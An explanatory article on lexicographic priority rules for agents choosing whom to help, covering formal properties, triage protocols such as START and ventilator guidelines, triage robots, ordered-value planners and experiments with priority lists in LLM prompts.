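# Lexicographic priority rules for autonomous agents that choose whom to help

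## What is a lexicographic priority rule, and how does it choose?

A lexicographic priority rule is a procedure for deciding whom to help first when there is not enough help for everyone. It compares people on a list of characteristics in a fixed order of importance. The first characteristic on which two people differ settles which of them comes first, and nothing further down the list can change the result. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words in the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because a comes before b, and the second letters would matter only if the first were the same.

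Institutions that hand out scarce goods have long relied on several principles at once. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) draws on social theorist Jon Elster's catalogue of them, which includes greatest need, waiting time, lotteries, and age and gender (women and children first into the lifeboats). These principles often conflict. In organ transplantation, the sickest patients commonly go first, even though overall results might be better if surgeons operated on less sick patients earlier in their wait. A lexicographic rule is one way to settle such conflicts. It ranks the principles and never lets a lower one overrule a higher one. Designers must also decide how to settle these conflicts when they build an autonomous agent (a robot or program that acts without a person approving each step) that may be able to reach only one of several injured people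 in time.

### The definition and the procedure

A criterion is a characteristic of a person or case that the rule checks, such as urgency. For any two people, a criterion must either place one ahead of the other or leave them tied. "Better" on a criterion means having the stronger claim to help, so someone more likely to die is "better" on urgency.

The rule then takes one sentence: x ranks above y if x is better on the first criterion on which they differ. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, gives the formal version. Number the criteria 1, 2, 3 and so on, from most to least important. Then

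x ≻ y if and only if there is a criterion k such that x is strictly better than y on k, and x and y tie on every criterion i < k.

If no such k exists in either direction, x and y tie overall.

Many public allocation rules use criteria that a person either meets or does not. In *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, Huang and Lee (2026) write each applicant to such a rule as a string of ones and zeros and compare two strings at the first digit where they differ. Suppose a housing authority checks disability, then homelessness, then veteran status. The rule ranks a disabled veteran who has a home (101) first, a disabled non-veteran who has a home (100) second, and a homeless veteran without a disability (011) third. Huang and Lee contrast this with a simpler rule that looks only at the most important criterion each applicant meets. The simpler rule ignores veteran status for anyone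 who already qualifies through disability, so the two disabled applicants would tie instead of the veteran ranking higher.

To pick one person from a list, an agent can proceed by elimination:

1. Treat everyone on the list as a candidate and start with the most important criterion.
2. Find the best value of that criterion among the candidates, and strike off everyone with a worse value.
3. If one candidate remains, help that person.
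4. If several remain, move to the next criterion and repeat step 2.
5. If several remain after the last criterion, stop. The rule leaves them tied, and the agent needs some other way to choose, such as a random draw.

Elimination and the pairwise definition always agree. Anyone eliminated on a criterion had tied with the eventual winner on all earlier ones and did worse on that one, so the pairwise definition also ranks them below the winner. To rank the whole list, the agent removes the winner and runs the procedure again on the rest.

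With several identical units to give out, the agent works down the ranking until the supply is gone. If too few units remain for everyone in a tied group, Huang and Lee's model gives each member of that group an equal chance. This assumes that everyone costs the same to help. Where costs vary, the people who receive help may not be those ranked highest, whatever kind of ranking is used. *AllotNet* (2026), for example, describes software that scores households for humanitarian aid by a method that is not lexicographic. In a test on 400,000 synthetic households, only 384 of the 1,000 with the best scores received aid, because the software spent its budget where each dollar met the most need and the other 616 were more expensive to help.

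### A worked example

Suppose an agent can help one of three people and checks four criteria in this order: urgency, benefit, child before adult, and waiting time. Urgency is the probability that the person dies within the hour without help. Benefit is the amount by which help lowers that probability.

| Person | Urgency | Benefit | Child or adult | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.02 | adult | 5 minutes |
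| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | child | 40 minutes |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | adult | 60 minutes |

Help would cut A's risk of death from 0.81 to 0.79. It would cut B's or C's from 0.80 to 0.10.

The rule ranks A first, B second and C third. A ranks above both B and C on urgency alone, because 0.81 is more than 0.80. B and C tie on urgency and benefit, so the third criterion decides between them, and it puts B, the child, before C, the adult. Waiting time doesn't affect any of these comparisons, so C gets no credit for having waited twelve times as long as A. The agent has followed the rule exactly, but its choice of A looks wrong because help would barely change A's chances.

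Age is a tiebreaker here, meaning a criterion that applies only when all higher criteria are equal. Waiting time is also a tiebreaker, but it isn't needed in this case. If B were an adult, B and C would tie on the first three criteria, and the rule would choose C because C has waited 60 minutes and B only 40.

Real triage protocols (triage means sorting people by priority for treatment when staff cannot treat everyone at once) contain tiebreakers of both sorts. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) describes New York State's 2015 guidelines, which give priority to the patients most likely to survive with a ventilator. The guidelines favour patients aged 17 or younger only if a child and an adult have equal or nearly equal chances of survival and no other clinical evidence separates them. A strict lexicographic rule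 would apply this tiebreaker only when the chances were exactly equal. If all the tied patients are adults, the guidelines call for a random process such as a lottery. They reject first come, first served, on the ground that it penalises people without reliable transport and people who delay seeking care because they distrust the health system. The *Israeli Position Paper* on triage during the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, used first come, first served for ties that remained.

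The lexicographic form doesn't determine the tiebreaker or the order of the criteria. Whoever writes the rule chooses both, and the order can matter a great deal. Swapping urgency and benefit in the example changes the ranking to B, C, A.

### Formal properties

A lexicographic ranking is complete, so for any two people it either puts one above the other or leaves them tied. It is also transitive, so if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Mandler proves both. The ranking is complete because either no criterion separates the two people, and they tie, or the first one that does decides between them. The proof of transitivity uses the first criterion that separates x from y or y from z. If there is none, all three tie. Otherwise, all three are level on every earlier criterion. On this one, x is at least as good as y and y is at least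 as good as z, with a real difference in at least one of the two comparisons, so x is strictly better than z and ranks above z. The ranking therefore has no cycles, and an agent with a finite list of people can always find someone whom nobody outranks.

The rule needs no weights. Its designer has to rank urgency above benefit, but doesn't have to decide how many points of benefit are worth one point of urgency, as a weighted score requires.

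The rule also uses only the order of values on each criterion. Raising A's urgency from 0.81 to 0.99 does not change the ranking, because A was already ahead on urgency and the size of the lead has no effect. An agent could therefore work with judgements such as "more urgent", "less urgent" and "equally urgent", without any probabilities.

The last property causes most of the argument. The rule allows no compensation, meaning that an advantage on one criterion cannot make up for a disadvantage on another. A would still come first even if B's benefit rose to 0.80, so that help would certainly save B, and B had waited all day.

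Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, studied this property in general. He called a system of preferences noncompensatory if the choice between two options depends only on which criteria favour each option, not on by how much. Lexicographic rules fit this definition, but so do others, such as the rule that puts x above y whenever x is better on more criteria. That rule ignores the size of every difference, yet it lets two lesser criteria together override the most important one. It also has the serious defect that it can fail to rank anyone first. Suppose X is high, low and middle on three criteria, Y is middle, high and low, and Z is low, middle and high. Then X beats Y on the first and third criteria, Y beats Z on the first and second, and Z beats X on the second and third.

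Fishburn proved that this trouble is hard to avoid. A noncompensatory system must be lexicographic if it produces a proper ranking, in which both preferences and ties carry over from pair to pair, and if every criterion has at least three levels that the ranking treats as different. Under those conditions, a designer who wants a consistent ranking and does not let the size of differences count has to use a fixed order of criteria. The three-level condition is essential, because ranking people by how many yes-or-no criteria they meet is consistent but not lexicographic. "Child or adult" has only two levels, so the theorem does not cover the example of A, B and C as it stands, and the rule there is lexicographic only because its designer wrote it that way.

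The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954, as Mandler recounts, that giving each person a single number cannot reproduce a lexicographic ranking when the criteria can take any value on a continuous scale. Suppose such numbers existed for a rule that ranks people by urgency and then by benefit. At each level of urgency, a person with a large benefit would need a higher number than a person with a small one, so each level would occupy its own stretch of the number line. No two stretches could overlap, because everyone at a higher level of urgency outranks everyone at a lower one. Each stretch would then contain a fraction that no other stretch contains. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the numbers cannot exist. An agent can still reproduce the ranking by using one number per criterion and comparing them in order. A single number per person also works if the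 agent records its criteria in finitely many steps, such as hundredths.

### Exclusion tests, leximin and ordered duties

An exclusion test removes people before any ranking begins. New York's ventilator guidelines start with such a test. A patient has no access to a ventilator if they have a condition on a short list, limited to those that bring immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment. An exclusion test gives the same result as the first criterion of a lexicographic rule while help is scarce, but not when there is enough for everyone. Suppose an agent has three units of help for A, B and C, and only A's benefit is below 0.05. A test that excludes anyone below 0.05 leaves A with nothing and one unit unused. A lexicographic rule whose first criterion is "benefit of at least 0.05" ranks A last, but A still receives the third unit.

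*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models several triage protocols using the records of 2,365 ventilated patients in New York City. The model put patients who met an exclusion criterion in the lowest priority category instead of excluding them outright, so they received a ventilator only if a surplus remained. The protocols disagree on what counts as an exclusion. Saskatchewan's protocol excludes patients with the most severe grade of heart failure. Maryland's adds four points to their triage score, where a higher score means lower priority, so patients whose other organs are healthy can make up some of the loss. Neither an exclusion test nor a lexicographic rule allows this kind of compensation.

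Leximin is a different idea, despite the similar name. It compares distributions of welfare across a whole group and ranks higher the one in which the worst-off person does better. If the worst-off do equally well, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on. *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022), which studies rules for assigning things to people based on their reported preferences, describes a leximin rule as one that lexicographically maximises the expected utilities of the worst-off. Leximin goes through people's welfare ranks in order, whereas a priority rule goes through criteria such as urgency and age.

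In the example of A, B and C, leximin and the priority rule can make the same choice or different ones, depending on whether help would benefit A. If welfare is measured by each person's chance of surviving the hour, helping A makes the three chances, from lowest to highest, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21. Helping B or C makes them 0.19, 0.20 and 0.90. Leximin chooses A, as the priority rule does, because the lowest chance is then 0.20 rather than 0.19. If help would do nothing for A, helping A would leave the chances at 0.19, 0.20 and 0.20. Leximin would then choose B or C, because the lowest two chances are the same either way and the highest would be 0.90 rather than 0.20. The priority rule would still choose A, who remains the most urgent case. Leximin ranks helping B and helping C equally, because swapping their chances leaves the same three figures and the measure ignores age.

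Some writers on AI safety use the same structure for an agent's duties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that complying with an instruction to shut down should take lexical priority over helping a person with a task, so that no amount of helpfulness can outweigh the instruction. It suggests a similar order for language models, with moral principles in the developer's system-level instructions placed above what a user asks for. Such an order ranks the agent's duties and doesn't determine whether A should come before B. An agent could follow a strict order of duties and still choose among injured people by lottery, or it could rank people lexicographically while weighing its duties against one another. If an agent uses both orders and receives a shutdown instruction on its way to A, its order of duties requires it to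 stop, regardless of how it ranks A, B and C.

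## Why do designers use a fixed order, and how do they build it into an agent?

A designer who adopts a lexicographic rule accepts that the agent will sometimes go to someone it can barely help and leave someone else it could probably save. Designers accept this mostly for practical reasons. With a fixed order, the designer has less to justify, the agent has less to measure, and other people can better predict what the agent will do.

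### The case for a fixed order

With a fixed order, designers don't have to choose weights, as they would for a score that multiplies each criterion by a weight and adds the results. People who would never agree on how many minutes of waiting make up for one percentage point of benefit may still agree that benefit matters more. But designers have to defend the claim that no amount of urgency can make up for any loss of benefit, just as they would have to defend a weight.

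The rule's decisions can also be explained in one line. "B came before C because B is a child" is a complete explanation. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, make the same argument for a robot that ranks its possible plans by ordered values. They concede that it is hard to explain briefly why the robot chose one plan out of all its options, but explaining why it preferred that plan to a particular alternative is easy, because a single value or set of values decides between them. A short reason can still be a poor one, such as helping A before B because A's risk was 0.81 and B's was 0.80.

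A fixed order needs little data because the agent can stop measuring once a criterion has decided whom to help. This saves time in the field. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes ground robots that need ten to fifteen seconds of sensor data for one reading of heart rate or breathing. Suppose an agent is looking for the first person to help among 100 casualties, and the first criterion leaves 20 of them tied at the top. It then needs a second reading from only those 20, which saves 20 minutes if each reading takes 15 seconds.

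The same feature makes the agent predictable. A tester can predict that no change in waiting time will move C above someone more urgent, and can check the agent against that prediction. Adding a new criterion at the bottom of the list can break ties but cannot reverse any ranking the agent already makes, whereas adding one to a weighted score can change any close decision.

Finally, a fixed order prevents the most important claim from being traded away for lesser ones. Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that has two values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and cannot satisfy both. If the robot only minimizes the number of values it breaks, killing someone and leaving the door open are equally good, because each breaks one value. Ranking human life first makes leaving the door open the better choice. A score with a large weight on human life would do the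 same here, but enough lesser values could together exceed that weight, whereas under a fixed order they can never outweigh a higher value.

### Rawls's lexical priority

The best-known philosophical statement of this last idea is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which proposes principles for the main institutions of a society. Rawls required a society to secure equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and only then to apply the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. He called this a lexical order because he found "lexicographical" too cumbersome. Under this order, a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty itself, and not for a gain in income, however large.

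Rawls was responding to a view he called intuitionism, which holds that there are several basic principles of justice and no rule for weighing them, so people must balance them by judgement in each case. He accepted that any theory relies on judgement somewhere, but he wanted to reduce that reliance. A fixed order does so because nobody has to balance the principles.

Rawls wrote that a lexical order cannot in general be strictly correct, and he offered it as "an illuminating approximation under certain special though significant conditions". The priority of liberty holds only when a society is well enough off for its members to exercise their liberties effectively. Poorer societies may restrict some liberties if they must do so to reach that point. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he added that a principle guaranteeing people's basic needs might come before the liberties.

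Rawls also observed that the earlier principles in a lexical order must make limited demands that a society can meet, or the later ones will never apply. This condition matters more for an agent choosing whom to help. Equal liberty can meet it, but maximising total welfare cannot, because there is almost always more welfare to gain and any later principle would never be used. Ranking people by urgency measured to the hundredth creates a similar problem. Two people seldom have exactly the same urgency, so the agent would rarely consider benefit or age. "Find everyone who has stopped breathing and open their airway" is a limited demand that a responder can meet before moving on to the next rule.

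Rawls was also writing about constitutions and economies. His reasons for putting liberty first concern citizens' standing as equals, and they don't show that urgency should outrank benefit in a rescue.

### One-reason heuristics

Psychologists have tested whether a fixed order also gives accurate answers. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied how to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The clues were nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city has a university or a team in the top football league. Their rule, take-the-best, first checks whether the person has heard of only one of the cities, and if so picks that one. Otherwise it goes through the clues from most to least reliable, stops at the first one that is true of only one city, and picks that city. A clue's reliability is how often it picks the larger city, among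 pairs where it is true of only one.

In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein then compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which fits a weight to every clue, on 20 data sets. Regression was right 77% of the time on the cases used to fit both methods, and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, and regression used 7.7.

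Regression lost its lead because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Take-the-best is less prone to this because it has less to fit. However, the margin was only three points, and ordinary regression does nothing to limit overfitting. A version that penalises large weights would have been a stronger comparison.

Ignoring the remaining clues can also leave the answer unchanged. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that a fixed order and a weighted score always give the same answer when the clues are yes-or-no and each weight is larger than all the later ones put together. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the last three add up to 7, so they can never outweigh the first.

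Medicine uses fixed-order rules too. In 1997 Lee Green and David Mehr described a three-question tree for deciding which patients with suspected heart trouble should go to a coronary care unit. A patient with a particular change on the electrocardiogram goes there at once. Otherwise, a patient whose main complaint isn't chest pain gets an ordinary bed. Everyone else goes to the unit if they have at least one of a few further warning signs.

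These results support using lexicographic rules for prediction, which is only part of what an agent uses them for. The question of which city is larger has a right answer, and every clue is evidence about it. An agent that estimates who will die within the hour is also making a prediction, because breathing, pulse and alertness are all evidence about one outcome, and someone can check afterwards who died. But no data set can show that ranking urgency above age is more accurate than the reverse, because the choice between those orders is not a prediction.

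### START, question by question

The field triage protocol START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) uses a fixed order for the part of the job that the psychological evidence supports. The fire department of Newport Beach, California, and Hoag Hospital developed it in 1983 so that responders with little medical training could sort casualties in under a minute each. The responder goes through these questions and stops at the first answer that assigns a label:

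1. Can the person walk? The responder asks everyone who can walk to move to a chosen spot and labels them green, for minor injuries.
2. Is the person breathing? If not, the responder opens the airway. Someone who still doesn't breathe gets a black label, for dead or beyond help. Someone who starts breathing gets a red label, for immediate treatment.
3. Is the person taking more than 30 breaths a minute? If so, the label is red.
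4. Is the circulation poor? The label is red if there is no pulse at the wrist. Older versions of START use a different sign, in which colour takes more than two seconds to return to a fingernail after the responder presses it.
5. Can the person follow a simple instruction, such as squeezing a hand? If not, the label is red. If so, it is yellow, for treatment that can wait.

The red group is treated first, then yellow, then green. Within the decision tree, a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad result on another. A casualty who takes 32 breaths a minute is labelled red even with a strong pulse and a clear head.

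A responder could ask questions 3, 4 and 5 in any order and assign the same labels, because all three lead to red. Moving question 1, however, could change a label. A casualty who can walk but takes 32 breaths a minute gets a green label, but would get a red one if the question about breathing rate came first. This is one reason for responders to re-examine the green group later.

START also includes a rough test of benefit, which it places above urgency. A person who doesn't breathe even with an open airway gets the lowest priority, despite being in the greatest danger, because a responder with many other casualties can do little for them. The tree has no other test of benefit, and none for age or waiting time. If twenty people get red labels and there are five ambulances, someone needs another way to choose among them.

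### What triage robots decide

A robot could work through START's questions, but the robots engineers have built for mass-casualty incidents mostly collect information and leave the order of treatment to people. Several were entries in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency in which teams find casualties in staged disasters and report on their vital signs, alertness and injuries.

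Hughes and colleagues built the University of Pennsylvania's entry. A drone flies over the site, detects people and gives each one a position and an identity number. Ground robots then examine the casualties at close range. They estimate breathing rate with a thermal camera and report a radar reading only when the camera cannot produce a result, so the two sensors have a fixed order of priority. To check for injuries, each robot uses an image model to answer short questions about two views of the casualty, such as whether there is trauma to the torso. The robot reports an injury if the answer is "yes" for either view. It also asks casualties to speak and checks whether the answer is coherent.

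People do the rest of the job. An operator tells the robot when it is in the right place to start measuring vital signs, and driving to casualties autonomously was still a goal for later work. The report goes to first responders, or to DARPA for scoring in the competition. Responders see each casualty as a map icon coloured by severity, and they decide whom to treat first. Hughes and colleagues give no rule for turning the readings into a colour, so it is unclear from their account whether the robot applies a fixed order at that step.

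Inaccurate readings would limit any rule built on them. In the team's own tests, the best of three methods detected severe bleeding correctly in 50.5% of cases, about the same as chance on a yes-or-no question. The best results for head injuries and eye alertness were 83.5% and 80.6%. The heart-rate network in the first year's system tended to output 72 to 78 beats a minute regardless of the true rate. If severe bleeding came first in a lexicographic rule, errors in detecting it would decide many cases before the more accurate readings had any effect.

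An older system leaves more of the sorting to the machine and doesn't use a fixed order. *ARTEMIS* (Senthilkumaran, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-legged robot programmed to approach casualties, ask about their symptoms and give each one a level from 1, the most critical, to 5. A neural network assigns the level by combining up to 207 facts about the person. The researchers trained it on emergency-department records from the Yale New Haven health system. The levels in those records come from the Emergency Severity Index, a short series of questions that nurses answer in a fixed order, so the network was learning to imitate the results of such an order.

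It assigned the right level in 74% of cases overall, in 99% at level 1 and in only 55% at level 3. The level 1 figure could be quite different for real critical casualties, because only 0.1% of the cleaned records were at that level and the team generated synthetic cases to even out the numbers. Here, too, the robot only assigns labels, which first responders use to decide whom to assess next.

### How ventilator instruments are put together

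Hospitals wrote much fuller priority orders for the COVID-19 pandemic, when they feared having too few ventilators. These orders usually begin with clinical criteria, meaning facts about a patient's illness and chance of survival. Many then add non-clinical criteria, such as age or work in health care. They end with tiebreakers for patients who are still tied. A criterion can belong to both of the last two groups, as age often does, because a tiebreaker is defined by its place in the order and can use any kind of fact.

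Under New York's 2015 guidelines, clinicians first apply the exclusion test, then work out a patient's SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the ratings. The score places the patient in a colour category, with totals above 11 in the lowest. Clinicians repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who isn't improving may lose the ventilator to someone else. The preference for children and the lottery apply only between patients in the same category.

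In 2020, Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published a model policy that combines points with a fixed order. A patient gets 1 to 4 points for organ failure, and 2 or 4 more for other illnesses that are likely to shorten life. The policy sorts the totals into three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 8 points), and lower totals get higher priority. Ties go to the patient at an earlier stage of life, and a lottery settles any that remain. Healthy lungs can offset a weak heart in the clinical score, but a younger patient never goes ahead of an older one in a better clinical group. If a hospital treats everyone in a group as tied, age can decide between a patient with 1 point and a patient with 3. Some critics make a related objection to tiebreakers, that they let a factor most people think should count for little decide the whole outcome.

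People apply these instruments. In New York's version, the treating doctor supplies the clinical facts, and a triage officer or committee with no role in the patient's care assigns the category, so that doctors don't have to choose between their own patients. Simulations like that of Walsh and colleagues show that a program could do the ranking, but it would still need clinicians to provide the scores.

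### A planner that compares plans level by level

Grandi and colleagues worked out in 2022 how a robot could apply a fixed order to everything it does, and not only to a list of people. Their planner compares whole plans, which are sequences of actions. The designer writes each value as a statement that a plan either satisfies or breaks, such as "nothing dangerous ever happens", and sorts the values into levels of priority. Let Sₖ(p) be the set of values at level k that plan p satisfies. Then plan p is better than plan q under the following condition:

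p ≻ q if and only if there is a level k such that Sₖ(p) contains everything in Sₖ(q) and at least one value more, and Sᵢ(p) = Sᵢ(q) for every level i < k.

This is the definition of a lexicographic rule, except that each level holds a set of values instead of a single criterion. The rule therefore cannot rank two plans if they first differ at a level where each satisfies a value that the other breaks. Grandi and colleagues also define a version that counts how many values each plan satisfies at a level. That version can rank any two plans, but it treats all values on the same level as interchangeable.

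Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone standing in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, or it can sound a loud horn. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It also has the goals of reaching its destination and of arriving without delay. Away from the operating theatre, the two plans compare as follows:

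| Plan | Never dangerous | Never annoying | Arrives | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sound horn, then move | yes | no | yes | yes |

If the goals rank last, below safety and avoiding annoyance, the robot asks politely, because both plans are safe but only asking avoids annoyance. For an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the designer can move the goals above avoiding annoyance. The robot then sounds the horn, because that plan achieves both goals and asking achieves only one. Near the operating theatre the horn is dangerous, so the robot asks under either order. Grandi and colleagues call the position of the goals the robot's degree of morality. They recommend that designers limit the range of positions so that no delivery can come before safety.

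An agent can compare two plans quickly, and the time this takes grows manageably with the size of the problem. Finding out whether a better plan exists is much harder. It belongs to a class of problems, called PSPACE-complete, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Ordinary robot planning has the same difficulty, so it doesn't come from ordering the values.

The planner fits the choice among A, B and C less well. Its values are statements that a plan either satisfies or breaks, and Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that it handles poorly those values that plans can satisfy partly. Benefit is a matter of degree, so a designer would have to replace it with something like "help a person whose risk falls by at least 0.5" and then justify the cut-off. The model also assumes that there is a single robot, that it has complete knowledge of its surroundings, and that only its own actions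 change them. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried the planner on a robot.

### Priority lists in prompts

Designers of agents built on large language models can do this more quickly by writing the order in plain English in the agent's instructions. This method assumes that a model will keep to one order in every situation, but *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) represents a model's priorities as a graph that can change with the context. Two experiments from 2026 give some evidence of what such instructions achieve.

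Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, placed 100 agents in Sugarscape, a simulated world in which each agent needs both sugar and spice and dies if it runs out of either. Agents can gather both from the ground or trade for them with neighbours. Some agents received an "altruist" prompt with a numbered list headed "decision priority". An agent in critical condition was to save itself first, because "dead helpers can't help". Next, it was to move towards any other agent in critical condition. If it had a surplus, it was to look for agents who were running low, and otherwise it was to gather resources. Like START, the list has no rule for choosing between two agents in critical condition. An "exploiter" prompt had a similar list, with the agent's own safety first and the richest ground second.

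In the clearest comparison, Hsing and colleagues gave the exploiter prompt, with the same written list, to two populations that differed only in training. One used a model fine-tuned on examples of cooperative argument from a different game, and the other used the unmodified model. The fine-tuned agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters and 85% of them avoided starvation, compared with 21.6% and 13% for the unmodified agents.

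The trained agents may still have been following the list. The prompt defined success as maximum wealth, and they died with three times as much sugar and spice as the others, so trading may have been the better way to follow the list. It is unclear whether they did, because Hsing and colleagues recorded trades, survival, lifespan, wealth and changes in the agents' stated outlook, but not whether an agent dealt with the first item on its list before the second.

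Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, came closer to measuring that. They gave three agents a target order for five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each agent's target was as different as possible from the order it already showed. GPT-5.4, for instance, was to put care first, then authority, purity, loyalty and fairness. The agents then carried out tasks in which two values conflicted, though the task description mentioned neither. A second language model scored how far each agent's actions served each value, and Dong and colleagues used these scores to infer the order implied by the agent's behaviour.

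When the prompt included the target order, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in exactly the right place, hardly better than the average of one expected from a random order. But counting only exact matches is a harsh measure. GPT-5.4 scored zero even though it moved care from fifth place to second.

Results were much better when Dong and colleagues supplied the order as a skill, a set of instructions built into the software through which the agent uses its tools. The average rose to 3.7 of five values, and GPT-5.4 reproduced its whole target order. Judging from the averages, the third agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got three values right with either a prompt or a skill, so the entire gain came from GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The comparison is also somewhat biased toward skills, because Dong and colleagues tested prompts in one basic setup and skills in three more elaborate ones, then counted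 only each agent's best result of the three.

Even a perfect score on this test would not make an agent's behaviour lexicographic. Dong and colleagues estimated a strength for each value with a standard statistical model, in which the probability that value v prevails over value u is

θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ),

where θ is the strength. If care is twice as strong as authority, care prevails in two conflicts out of three and ranks higher. Under a lexicographic rule with care on top, it would prevail every time the two options differed on care at all.

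## When does a tiny difference decide the wrong way?

An agent that follows its order of criteria perfectly will still help A before B because A's case is slightly more urgent, with a 0.81 risk of dying within the hour compared with B's 0.80. Over 100 such choices, helping the people in A's position would save about 2 lives, compared with about 70 if the agent helped those in B's position.

### The implied exchange rate

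A weighted score can show how highly someone would have to value urgency to agree with the rule. Give urgency the weight v and benefit the weight w. A then scores higher than B only if

0.81v + 0.02w > 0.80v + 0.70w,

which simplifies to 0.01v > 0.68w, or v > 68w. Urgency would have to weigh more than 68 times as much as benefit.

If A's lead were only 0.001, urgency would have to weigh more than 680 times as much. For a lead of d the figure is 0.68/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks. The rule chooses A however small the lead is, so no weight is large enough to match it in every case. Economists call this exchange rate between two goods the marginal rate of substitution. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2007), a study of how consumers choose products, points out that the rate is infinite under a lexicographic rule.

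The influence of benefit also changes abruptly. When A's urgency is 0.81 and B's is 0.80, A comes first and benefit is ignored. If A's urgency falls to exactly 0.80, the two tie and B comes first because its benefit is greater, though nobody at the scene could tell the two situations apart.

Urgency matters partly because it limits how much a person can benefit. Help cannot lower a risk by more than the risk itself, so someone with a 5% chance of dying can gain at most five percentage points. This reason no longer applies once the agent knows the benefit directly. The agent could still favor people in greater danger on the grounds that they are worse off and so have a stronger claim to help. But A's risk is only one percentage point higher than B's, which is a weak reason to let B die.

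A defender of lexicographic rules can reply that the designer should have put benefit first. The agent would then choose B, and it would never give up expected lives in a single choice. But a tiny difference in benefit would now override all the other criteria. Suppose help would lower an 85-year-old's risk by 0.71 and an eight-year-old's by 0.70. The agent would help the 85-year-old despite its preference for children. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved would accept that, but would have had no reason to put age on the list. New York's preference for children avoids this result because it also applies when the chances are nearly equal.

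The other reply is to accept the choice of A as a consequence of taking priority seriously. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) says explicitly that an AI agent with ranked objectives prefers an infinitesimal gain on the first objective to a large gain on the second. It suggests such objectives for cases where a critical safety requirement must come before everything else. Accepting the result is most plausible in those cases, because the first objective is to avoid something that nobody would trade for convenience or speed. Urgency is different, because everyone waiting for help is in some danger and the lower criterion is also about saving lives. Someone who accepts the choice of A must also accept it when A's lead is one in a million, and must then explain why B should come first when that lead disappears.

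### Debreu's theorem and the 9-3-1 coding

If both criteria are continuous, no formula that gives each person a single real number, whether a weighted sum or something more complex, can reproduce the lexicographic ranking. This is Debreu's theorem, and Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, builds the proof on two inequalities. For urgency x and benefit b, a formula V(x, b) would need V(x, 0.70) > V(x, 0.02) for every x between 0.7 and 1, and V(y, 0.02) > V(x, 0.70) whenever y > x. The intervals from V(x, 0.02) to V(x, 0.70) would then never overlap, so each urgency would have a different fraction inside its interval. That is impossible, because the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while there are too many real numbers between 0.7 and 1 to number this way.

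The obstacle disappears if each criterion has only finitely many levels. Kohli and Jedidi give the exact condition under which a weighted score reproduces a lexicographic order on such scales. For every criterion k,

(weight of k) × (smallest step on k) > sum over all lower criteria j of (weight of j) × (full range of j).

The smallest possible lead on one criterion must outweigh the largest possible combined deficit on all the lower ones. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition for yes-or-no clues, and the condition also applies to criteria with more levels.

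Suppose there are three criteria, each with the levels 0, 1 and 2, so the smallest step is 1 and the full range is 2. If the third criterion has a weight of 1, the second needs a weight above 1 × 2 = 2, so 3 is enough. The first needs a weight above 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, so 9 is enough. A person with levels 1, 0 and 0 then scores 9, and a person with levels 0, 2 and 2 scores 8, so the first person ranks higher, as the rule requires. The 27 possible combinations receive the scores 0 to 26, one each, as if the levels were the digits of a base-three number.

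Weights of 100, 10 and 1 would produce the same ranking, so Kohli and Jedidi warn against using such weights to measure how much each criterion matters. Still, a supporter of the rule has to believe that one step on the first criterion outweighs everything below it. That may be reasonable for a step from "stable" to "about to die", but it is much harder to believe for a step from 0.80 to 0.81.

Finer scales need more extreme weights. If urgency and benefit both run from 0 to 1 in hundredths, a weight ratio just above 100 is always enough. In thousandths, the ratio must be just above 1,000 to guarantee the same result. Having many criteria can also cause rounding errors. Six criteria with 1,000 levels each need 10¹⁸ different scores, but a standard floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, so the computer could round away differences on the last criterion.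 Comparing the criteria one at a time avoids this problem.

### How seldom the lower criteria decide

When criteria are measured on fine scales, the lower-ranked ones have almost no influence. Suppose each of four criteria has ten equally likely levels, and two people's levels are independent of each other and from one criterion to the next. The two people then have a 1 in 10 chance of tying on any one criterion, so the first criterion decides 90% of cases, the second 9%, the third 0.9% and the fourth 0.09%. With 100 levels, the first criterion alone decides 99%.

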